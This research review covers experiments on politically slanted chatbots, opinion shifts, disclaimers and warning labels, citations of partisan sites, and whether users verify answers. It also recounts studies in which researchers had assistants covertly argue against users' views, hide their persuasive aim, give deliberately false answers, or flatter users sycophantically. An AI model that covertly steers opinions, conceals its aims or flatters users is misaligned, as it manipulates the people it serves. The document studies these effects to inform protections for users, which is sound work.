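Fisher's and Xu's teams added the slant deliberately. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for slant that models already had. They asked 31 models to answer 46 policy questions as if they were American voters, and compared the answers with those of 60,000 real voters.

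A model that looks moderate on average can have strong leanings on particular subjects. Mistral Nemo gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on guns and policing. Users who know only which way a model leans overall could therefore correct for its slant in the wrong direction on some subjects.

The team then asked 1,500 Americans four policy questions each. For each question, they randomly decided whether the person would first talk with a chatbot for at least three minutes. They chose chatbots that had given extreme answers on that subject, but did not show those answers to participants. Participants requested information in about two-thirds of their messages and asked for the chatbot's position in only 3.5%.

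Discussing a question with the chatbot made people about 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model, with a margin of error from about 2 to 8 points. This is a net figure, so if some people moved away from the model's answer, more than 5 in every 100 must have moved towards it.

The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing, two subjects on which many Americans already have opinions. It did not vary detectably with people's interest in politics, how much news they followed or how familiar they were with chatbots.

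However, the experiment compared a conversation with a slanted model to no conversation. People without a chatbot received no information and typically answered within 16 seconds. A balanced chatbot might have moved some of the same people in the same direction, just by telling them about the subject.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, written either with no political instruction or with a liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

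Afterwards, people gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
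| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Accurate text can move opinion. For example, a summary of a strike can focus on the workers' grievances or on the disruption to the city without getting any facts wrong.

The liberal framing moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts. The conservative framing had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that instructions to write with a conservative framing may have conflicted with the model's leaning and produced less convincing text.

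The result for GPT-4o's default summaries is less certain. The summaries shifted opinion in the sample as a whole, but the effect was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis found moderate evidence for no effect in each group. The comparison also uses Wikipedia as the benchmark, which may itself be slanted.

The researchers deliberately chose obscure events. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) quotes Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, as saying that events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because many people already have firm views about them. Karell calls the effects modest but says they might accumulate over many uses, which the experiment didn't test.

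### Why chatbots did not leave British voters misinformed

More reassuring evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, said they had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs. On a differently worded question in the survey, the share was 9% of respondents.

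The researchers then asked another 1,147 people to look into two political subjects, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbots were ordinary versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral. Before and after doing this, people rated how much they agreed with a set of true and false statements.

People who used a chatbot and people who used a search engine both came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by nearly the same amount. On the study's statistical scale, doing research improved beliefs by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02. The trial found no clear difference between the two tools, but a small one remains possible, because the interval around the 0.02 runs from −0.09 to 0.13, wider than the range the researchers had defined in advance as negligible (−0.05 to 0.05). The chatbot users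 finished slightly faster, in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

In two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey (*AI chatbots and political learning*) found that people who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. Giving a chatbot good sources probably helps too. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's 2024 ballot measures. The chatbot improved voters' answers to in-depth questions and made them less overconfident.

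These findings are mostly compatible with the experiments on slant. Ordinary chatbots can teach people true things about immigration while a deliberately slanted one changes their views on immigration policy. In the history experiment, people could have learned only accurate facts about the Seattle strike and still formed different opinions of strikes.

Opinions also changed in the British trial. People who researched a subject became more progressive about it, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. This comparison would not reveal any slant that the chatbots and search results shared.

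A further experiment by the Institute, with 1,711 people, is harder to reconcile with the other findings. Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to flatter people's existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed beliefs or opinions more than ordinary GPT-4o did. But the analysis they describe does not account for which side the persuasive version argued for, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average.

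The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that worries about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That conclusion is fair for misinformation from ordinary models, but Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include models known for strong political bias, which might affect beliefs more.

### What happens over weeks of ordinary use

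Most of these experiments lasted minutes. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for about three months. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

In July 2026, researchers randomly assigned 4,423 participants to one of two versions of an AI assistant and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version covered both the benefits and the harms for mental health. The other argued for the benefits, did not volunteer the harms, and steered its web searches towards supporting sources. Of the experiments discussed here, this comes closest to testing a slanted default answer, because people asked about a subject and got either one side or both.

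The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks, between 0.06 and 0.08 after five to eight weeks, and 0.03 after nine weeks. The nine-week effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the margin of error includes effects as large as 0.11. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance.

People who had used the one-sided version were also less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health, and a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations remained eight weeks later. Leaving out evidence can therefore distort people's factual beliefs about what experts think, as well as their opinions.

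Participants could read and hear whatever they liked during those nine weeks. The fading could mean that some came across other accounts of social media, or just that they forgot the conversation. Nothing in the surveys shows that they looked for a correction.

For eight weeks in the main experiment, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject came up naturally. The comparison groups used the same assistant without these instructions.

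By the end, the covert arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. That was equivalent to a shift of about 1 person in 100 on whether they supported a payment of $1,500 a month, with a margin of error that includes zero. Some people in the comparison groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 people in 100.

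Part of the reason is that the assistant seldom made the covert arguments. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage the subject to come up. Even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest openings, but their views shifted no more.

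Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with forced conversations probably overstate the danger. That seems right for an assistant that inserts opinions nobody asked for, but it is less clear for a slanted default answer, which responds to a question the user chose to ask and can present one side throughout. In the main experiment, the sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in the covert conversations, versus 212 in the open one.

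### How far the results apply outside the experiments

| Experiment | Who raised the subject | Access to other views | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Researchers | None supplied | Straight afterwards |
| Xu and colleagues | Researchers | Both sides on the page, without working links | Straight afterwards |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Researchers | None supplied | Straight afterwards |
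| Shu and colleagues | Researchers | None supplied | Straight afterwards |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Researchers | Search engine, for the comparison group only | Straight afterwards |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | Researchers | Everyday sources | Nine weeks later |
| Velez and colleagues, covert arguments | Usually the assistant, when the conversation allowed | Everyday sources | End of the eight weeks |
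| Velez and colleagues, open argument | Researchers | None supplied | Straight afterwards |

Only the social-media test tracked what happened after the slant stopped. Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey on basic income but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long the 21-point shift from the open conversation lasted.

Forced exposure is the most serious problem for predicting what happens in everyday use. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. But these figures count conversations rather than people, and someone who rarely discusses politics with an assistant may still ask it about a ballot measure just before voting.

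Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, a tenth of them ask about a subject, and a slanted answer changes the opinions of 5 in every 100 who ask. It would then change the opinions of 500,000 people, or 1 user in 200, at least until the effect faded. The figure of 5 in 100 comes from people who had to spend three minutes on the subject, so it may be too high for people who only glance at an answer.

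People who ask chatbots about politics might also be harder to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect them to be unusually engaged and to have more settled views. But in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, people interested in politics changed their views about as much as everyone else. The participants hadn't chosen the subjects, though, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when they choose to ask.

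Unfamiliar subjects may have inflated some of the effects. Fisher, Shu and Velez's teams all chose subjects on which few people had firm opinions, and Xu and colleagues found that summaries of benefits worked best on people who knew little. The shifts on immigration and policing suggest that slanted answers can also change opinions on familiar subjects. People often consult an assistant because they don't know much about something, so results from unfamiliar subjects may still apply reasonably well to many of the questions they ask.

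Most of the experiments gave participants a task to finish and little reason to consult another source before answering. Participants usually had no hint that the AI's answer might be slanted. The results are therefore a better measure of how a slanted answer affects people who read nothing else than of how it affects people who check other sources.

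## Do users notice the slant, and does a warning protect them?

People see plenty of slant in AI answers when researchers ask them to look for it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans judge the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). People compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025), so they couldn't simply react to a brand. They made 180,126 judgements, an average of 18 each.

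On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats did in all but one. People saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's. The models from Elon Musk's xAI came second, although the company advertises its lack of bias. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, but the *Post*'s test in June 2026 suggests that the lean persists.

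### Two answers show more than one

One of the questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it, because it gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Someone who reads only that answer sees a coherent moral argument, and would notice that deterrence is missing only if they thought of it themselves. A Google model that the researchers had told to be neutral gave strong arguments from both sides. Anyone who reads both answers can see what the first left out.

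Comparing two answers can't reveal what both omit, and it shows only which one is further left. To say that both lean left, people need some idea of where the middle is, and here they used their own. Hall acknowledges that an accurate answer may seem slanted and that a neutral-sounding one may be wrong.

The raters also knew their job was to look for slant. An ordinary user sees only one answer and usually isn't looking for slant.

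### People who aren't looking

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured how many of 2,012 people noticed an AI system favouring sponsored products. When the system merely placed those products among the others, 11% to 12% of people reported any bias or steering. When it argued for them, 22% did. People who reported bias often named the wrong products if the system had merely placed the sponsored ones. Only 24% to 38% of the products they named were sponsored, compared with 80% when the system had argued for the sponsored ones.

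More people noticed the slant in Fisher and colleagues' political chatbots, where 54% recognised it afterwards. Those chatbots promoted one side over several messages, and people may expect bias more in politics than in shopping advice.

A provider that wants to influence people therefore has a reason to do it covertly, but covert influence may not achieve much. Velez and colleagues restrained their assistant's covert arguments to avoid arousing suspicion, which is probably one reason the arguments had so little effect. They also point out that slanting a model left or right on many subjects would give auditors more chances to detect the slant.

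### Biased suggestions while people write

Some AI influence works on people who barely notice the AI. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. The participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. As they typed, an AI assistant suggested completions that the researchers had set it to slant towards one side. Someone writing about whether the death penalty should be legal, for example, might see a suggestion that opposed it.

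In a survey afterwards, participants who had used the assistant expressed views closer to the AI's position. They shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. Most participants didn't realize that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced.

Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that even people who used none of the suggested text moved towards the AI's position. These people chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may differ from those who used them. But people who disagreed with the AI were probably the most likely to ignore it, which makes their shift more surprising.

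The researchers also showed the suggestions as static text, which had less influence than the same suggestions from a writing assistant. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, adds that new information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain their influence. Writing itself seems to contribute, since someone who works a suggestion into their own paragraph has made the argument themselves.

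Before the writing task, the researchers warned some participants that the AI would be biased. They told others afterwards that it had been. Neither message reduced the shift, which surprised the team because both methods had worked against misinformation in earlier studies.

### Telling people that ChatGPT favours the other party

A different kind of warning did reduce an AI's influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which the researchers had instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

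Before the conversation, participants saw one of three warnings or a blank screen. The undirected warning said that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The light partisan warning said that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the party the participant opposed. The strong partisan warning added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump.

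| Warning | Belief in the misconception afterwards, compared with no warning | Persuasion lost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected | 0.02 standard deviations higher (not significant) | About 2% |
| Light partisan | 0.18 standard deviations higher | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Strong partisan | 0.22 standard deviations higher | 28% (16% to 40%) |

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strong warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so ChatGPT still persuaded people, but less. About 34% of people fully reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the strong one. The details about Altman added little to the light warning.

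People stayed engaged despite the warnings. Those who saw the strong version wrote more and argued more, judging by an AI model's comparison of the transcripts, and they were not noticeably more dismissive. The strong warning encouraged correction-seeking in the sense that people challenged the AI's answers more, but they did so to defend a misconception the AI was trying to correct.

### Why some warnings work

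One explanation is that an undirected warning is too vague to act on. Readers who hear only that a source may be biased don't know which way to adjust, whereas a partisan warning tells them. The difference between the two warnings' effects fits this explanation well.

A general warning did help in another experiment. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with an AI that was trying to change their political views, and the warning reduced the change by 46% (interval 33% to 58%). In one of their two studies, some people also learned which side the AI would take, which made no significant difference. The margin of error for DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected warning makes a reduction of more than about 17% unlikely, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why the two experiments disagree.

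The wording of a warning might affect how well it protects users. DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected warning mentioned developers' efforts to produce balanced answers and described AI systems as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Orchinik and Rand's more alarming warning told people that AI models can have motives other than accuracy, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. This gave people a reason to be on guard against manipulation, not just honest mistakes.

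Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar contrast between labeling a chatbot as AI and showing people its instructions. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. People learned almost nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

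Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Judging by this experiment, that rule won't do much to limit persuasion. The small reminder in many assistants that they can make mistakes probably won't either, because it resembles the undirected warning that had no effect.

A warning about motives can't be the whole explanation, because Williams-Ceci's participants were told that the AI was biased and their views still shifted. The difference between writing and conversation may matter. In a conversation, users can dispute the AI's claim when they reply, and warned participants did so in both DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's. An autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of the user's own sentence, with no such turn for a reply.

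But warnings can fail in conversations too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that gave sycophantic advice, which sides too readily with the user. Detailed labels changed how people saw the AI but did not make them less susceptible to its advice. The paper also cites research in which labels failed to stop such an AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

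The AIs in the two American experiments mostly argued against what people already believed. Warnings may mainly help people resist messages they dislike anyway. If so, warnings would be weakest against a sycophantic assistant that guesses a user's politics and slants its answers to match.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that revealing the chatbot's instructions worked better on people who had initially opposed the policy it argued for, which counts somewhat against this idea. But their chatbot wasn't flattering the user, so the result may not carry over to sycophantic AI.

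The effect sizes also need careful interpretation. The reduction of nearly half that Orchinik and Rand found is about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the AI hadn't moved people very far. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and they expect that people might get used to a disclosure they see repeatedly.

### Distrusting a source is not the same as detecting a slant

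DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. Both warnings made it less persuasive, with no significant difference between the parties. This happened whether or not the warning was accurate, and even though ChatGPT was arguing for the experts' view. The participants had become more suspicious of ChatGPT, but not necessarily better at telling when it was misleading them.

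That suspicion can do harm if it extends to fair answers. If, for example, 20 of every 100 answers were slanted, and a slanted answer did as much harm as a fair one did good, a warning that reduced the influence of all 100 by 28% would leave people worse informed overall, because it would remove more good than harm. A warning that made people doubt only the slanted answers would be better, but these experiments didn't test for that, because each used an AI with a fixed aim and no fair answers for comparison.

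There is some evidence that the damage can be limited. Orchinik and Rand's warning lowered people's general trust in AI by less than one point out of 100, a change not significantly different from zero. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still reject an accurate answer. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning rather than just more sceptical.

The most effective disclosure in these studies was showing people the chatbot's instructions, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could do because they had written them. Much ordinary slant couldn't be disclosed this way. If a model leans left on immigration because of its training, for example, there is no instruction to show.

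The experiments also don't show whether a warning sends people to other sources, because the researchers measured what people believed after a conversation, not whether they then looked anything up. Under the checking rule, a believable warning should lead more people to check, because it raises p, the perceived chance that checking will reveal an error.

### Slant that comes from the sources

Readers have even less evidence of slant when it comes from the pages an assistant cites. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) describes a September 2026 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. The test used 12 "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that pose as independent local news. Six leaned left and six leaned right. NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots questions based on what these sites had recently published about candidates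 and issues in the midterm elections.

The chatbots cited a pink slime site in 81 of their 168 answers (48.2%), and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. ChatGPT cited such sites most often, in 17 of its answers (71%), and Grok least often, in 7 (29%). Each chatbot was asked only 24 questions, so this ranking is approximate. Left-leaning sites appeared three times as often as right-leaning ones, perhaps because they publish much more.

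The 48.2% applies to subjects that the partisan sites had covered, so the rate for election questions in general is probably much lower. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its $4.95-a-month browser extension would show its reliability ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. Anyone can check whether an answer cites a particular site, but NewsGuard relies partly on its own judgement to decide which sites count as pink slime.

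A test that didn't depend on NewsGuard's list had a similar result for ChatGPT. Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, that ChatGPT used a network of sites posing as local news in its answers about House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

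Chatbots do better with outright falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment, also with NewsGuard, in which six chatbots answered 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The first page of ordinary search results left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and AI summaries did worse than the search results. Some of the chatbots' failed answers included a warning, but it was easy to miss. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and expressed doubt about it only in the sixth paragraph.

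Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, NPR reports. A chatbot can often find fact-checks of a false story that has spread internationally, but it may find little independent coverage of a local election.

When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and said he had the most detailed published plan. It cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which presents itself as a source of reporting on southwest Michigan. The site had published 16 stories, all about McCann. That would be fairly obvious to anyone who looked at the site's headlines, but ChatGPT's answer gave voters little reason to do so.

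## Do users check an assistant's answer when checking is easy?

Some people check an answer even when nothing in it gives them a reason to. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured how often people check a chatbot's answer when a search button is next to it and they can earn money by being right.

### A search button beside the answer

The researchers recruited 231 people through Prolific and kept 199, excluding those who had paid little attention. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot's answer, with links, was already on the page, and participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on. The chatbot was right on three randomly chosen questions and wrong on the other three.

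The wrong answers were believable because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict. For the forest question, the chatbot named either Suriname, which was correct at the time, or French Guiana, which has more forest per person but is a French territory, not a country.

The search button opened Google's results for the question, without an AI summary. People could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They earned £12.50 an hour, plus an accuracy bonus of 10 pence a question.

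Of the participants, 82 opened at least one non-AI website for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. Some of the 63 asked the chatbot a follow-up question or consulted another AI tool instead, but 13% of all participants did none of these things.

The regression results imply that, on a question of medium difficulty, the average participant had about a 73% chance of answering correctly when the chatbot was right and about a 26% chance when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

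### Who checked

People opened websites about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Neither their knowledge of AI terms nor their familiarity with the subject made a detectable difference. The estimates imply that stable differences between people account for about 90% of the variation that the measured factors don't explain.

For most participants, checking was a habit rather than a reaction to the error. That makes sense if a wrong answer reads as well as a right one. Under the checking rule, people seem to have based p, the chance that checking would reveal an error, on their general opinion of chatbots rather than on the answer in front of them. This habit could help habitual checkers find omissions, because they look further without first having to notice that something is missing.

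The evidence that errors had no effect is limited, because only the 54 people who varied their behaviour could reveal a reaction to errors. The estimate is therefore imprecise, and the odds of checking a right answer could have been anywhere from 0.6 to 1.7 times the odds of checking a wrong one.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary website. They were more likely to ask the chatbot further questions, which meant checking the claim with the same system that had made it.

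Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something people had before the study, but they measured it after the six questions. By then, many of the people who checked had probably caught the chatbot making mistakes, which would have lowered their trust. Checking and distrust may therefore be linked partly because checking led to distrust.

The experiment probably overstates how much people check in everyday life. It put a search button on every page and rewarded accuracy, and most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the tracking extension. The errors were also factual. A minute's reading can settle whether French Guiana is a country, but finding what a fluent account of a protest leaves out may require reading several others. Readers of such an account also have no list of options from which to see that the answer could be different.

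### A friendlier tone

About half the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same facts but began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. The warm tone had no detectable effect on checking or on overall accuracy. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version.

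Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot's warmth increased agreement with wrong answers, because its effect on agreement with right answers fell just short of statistical significance. But the two estimates are almost the same size, so warmth may make people agree more whether or not the answer is correct. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained how they decided whether to trust it.

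### A video that could refute the assistant

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) made the correct answer even easier to find. They asked 917 people in the United States and Britain a total of 8,253 questions about news videos on the Louvre robbery, the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. Some people had only the videos, while others also had an AI assistant that had processed them. The videos lasted less than a minute for some groups and between one and five minutes for others.

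Each person went through three rounds of three questions. In one group, the assistant answered correctly in the first two rounds and then gave plausible but false answers in the third. People could detect a false answer by watching the relevant part of a video on the same screen.

In that third round, people answered about 45% of the questions on short videos and 60% of those on long ones without watching the relevant part. They got about 20% of these questions right. When they had watched the relevant part, their accuracy was far higher. It was 5 to 9 percentage points below that of people who had also watched it but had no assistant. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent.

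Some people reacted to the false answers by checking more often. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part on 7.9% of questions when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. This differs from what Yazan and colleagues found, perhaps because this assistant suddenly went from reliable to almost always wrong, so anyone who caught one false answer had good reason to check the next.

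Møller and colleagues stress that their results reflect trust built over two helpful rounds, not how people treat a deceptive assistant in general. That caution is fair, but everyday assistants earn trust in much the same way, by being right most of the time. A more serious limitation is that people doing paid online tasks can finish sooner by accepting the assistant's answer, and a wrong answer about the Louvre robbery has little effect on them.

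### Does checking decline with use?

People in the video experiment relied on the assistant more as they went through a session designed to last about 20 minutes. From the first round to the third, the share of questions on which they asked the assistant without watching the relevant part rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 67 people. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news photographs with headlines were real or fake, discussed each one with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

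Over the four weeks, participants' rate of agreement with the chatbot, measured by counting phrases such as "you're right", rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last. Based on participants' written comments, the researchers classed 14 people as becoming dependent on the AI and eight as becoming more sceptical of it. One participant who at first felt they were improving later said they had been "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the facts.

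These groups are not clear-cut, because the paper quotes that same participant as an example of both dependence and growing scepticism. People also kept questioning the chatbot, at a rate of 12.8% in the first session, 17.7% in the second and 15.6% in the third. The researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot misjudged, so agreeing with it more often was a reasonable response to experience.

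The study's best-known result is a fall of 15.3 percentage points in unaided accuracy. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a fall from before the study began, but the researchers compared the end of the last session with the end of the first. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had any help that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. That pattern fits tiredness or short-term reliance on the chatbot better than a lasting loss of skill. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so it can't rule out that the later items were harder.

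Danry told MIT News that people learn to judge for themselves better from chatbots that ask questions than from chatbots that give direct answers. In the study, people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions spotted more fakes on their own afterwards. But this was one of many correlations the researchers tested, and they didn't assign people to a chatbot that asked more questions.

### What people say they do

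Surveys suggest that a fair number of people follow links from chatbots. According to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of people across 27 markets say they always or often click through to the original news source. Only 9% use chatbots for news at all, so that is more than four in ten of those users. People who use chatbots for news tend to be unusually interested in news.

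About half of the chatbot users who click through say they want more detail. Chatbot users who click through are also more likely than people who click from search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is.

*Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey that Ipsos conducted for the Association of Online Publishers, whose members lose visitors when people don't click links. In the survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary.

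About a quarter of monthly users of Google's AI Mode said they finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves concludes that habitual use makes people stop there. Alternatively, people who are satisfied with AI answers may use them more often.

The survey suggests that distrust doesn't always lead people to check. About a third of people felt no need to click when they completely trusted the source, and about the same share felt no need when they completely distrusted it. People who think a source is worthless may ignore it instead of checking it.

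### What the logs record

Records of behaviour mostly show fewer clicks. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over references in ChatGPT's answers about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12%. No other assistant in the study had higher rates. People were satisfied even with answers from assistants whose references were less accurate.

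Conversation logs show that users also check answers by questioning the assistant itself. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an AI model to classify 368,644 user replies to answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

That is a substantial share, but it covers only people who wrote back, so it leaves out anyone who believed the answer and left. About two-thirds of the replies came from conversations that users chose to share publicly, and those conversations may not be typical.

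Clicks may be rare partly because few answers include links. In the logs, about 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. The saved conversations may have lost some of the links that users saw.

*The AI Fluency Index* (2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on in 85.7% of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Asking for a shorter version of a letter would count as building on a reply, so the figure doesn't measure how many users checked an answer. The sample also excluded conversations without several exchanges, so it missed people who took the first answer and left.

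Users seem to scrutinize Claude's work less when it looks finished. When Claude produced something such as a document, an app or code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Anthropic notes that people may have tested these products outside the conversation.

### Why the figures disagree

| Source | What counts as checking | Share |
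|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Saying one always or often clicks through | More than 40% of people who use chatbots for news |
| Reeves | Saying one would click at least one media link | 26% of ChatGPT users |
| Yazan and colleagues | Opening an ordinary website | About 55% of answers |
| Biswas and Lin | Questioning or disputing the answer in the next message | 28.7% of replies |
| Møller and colleagues | Asking the assistant, then watching the relevant part of the video | 8% to 16% of questions |
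| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking a source cited in Google's AI summary | 1% of page visits |

Much of the disagreement arises because the surveys count people, while the logs count answers, replies or page visits. If 26% of users click links, but each does so for only one answer in ten, a survey can accurately show that 26% of users click while a log accurately shows clicks on 2.6% of answers.

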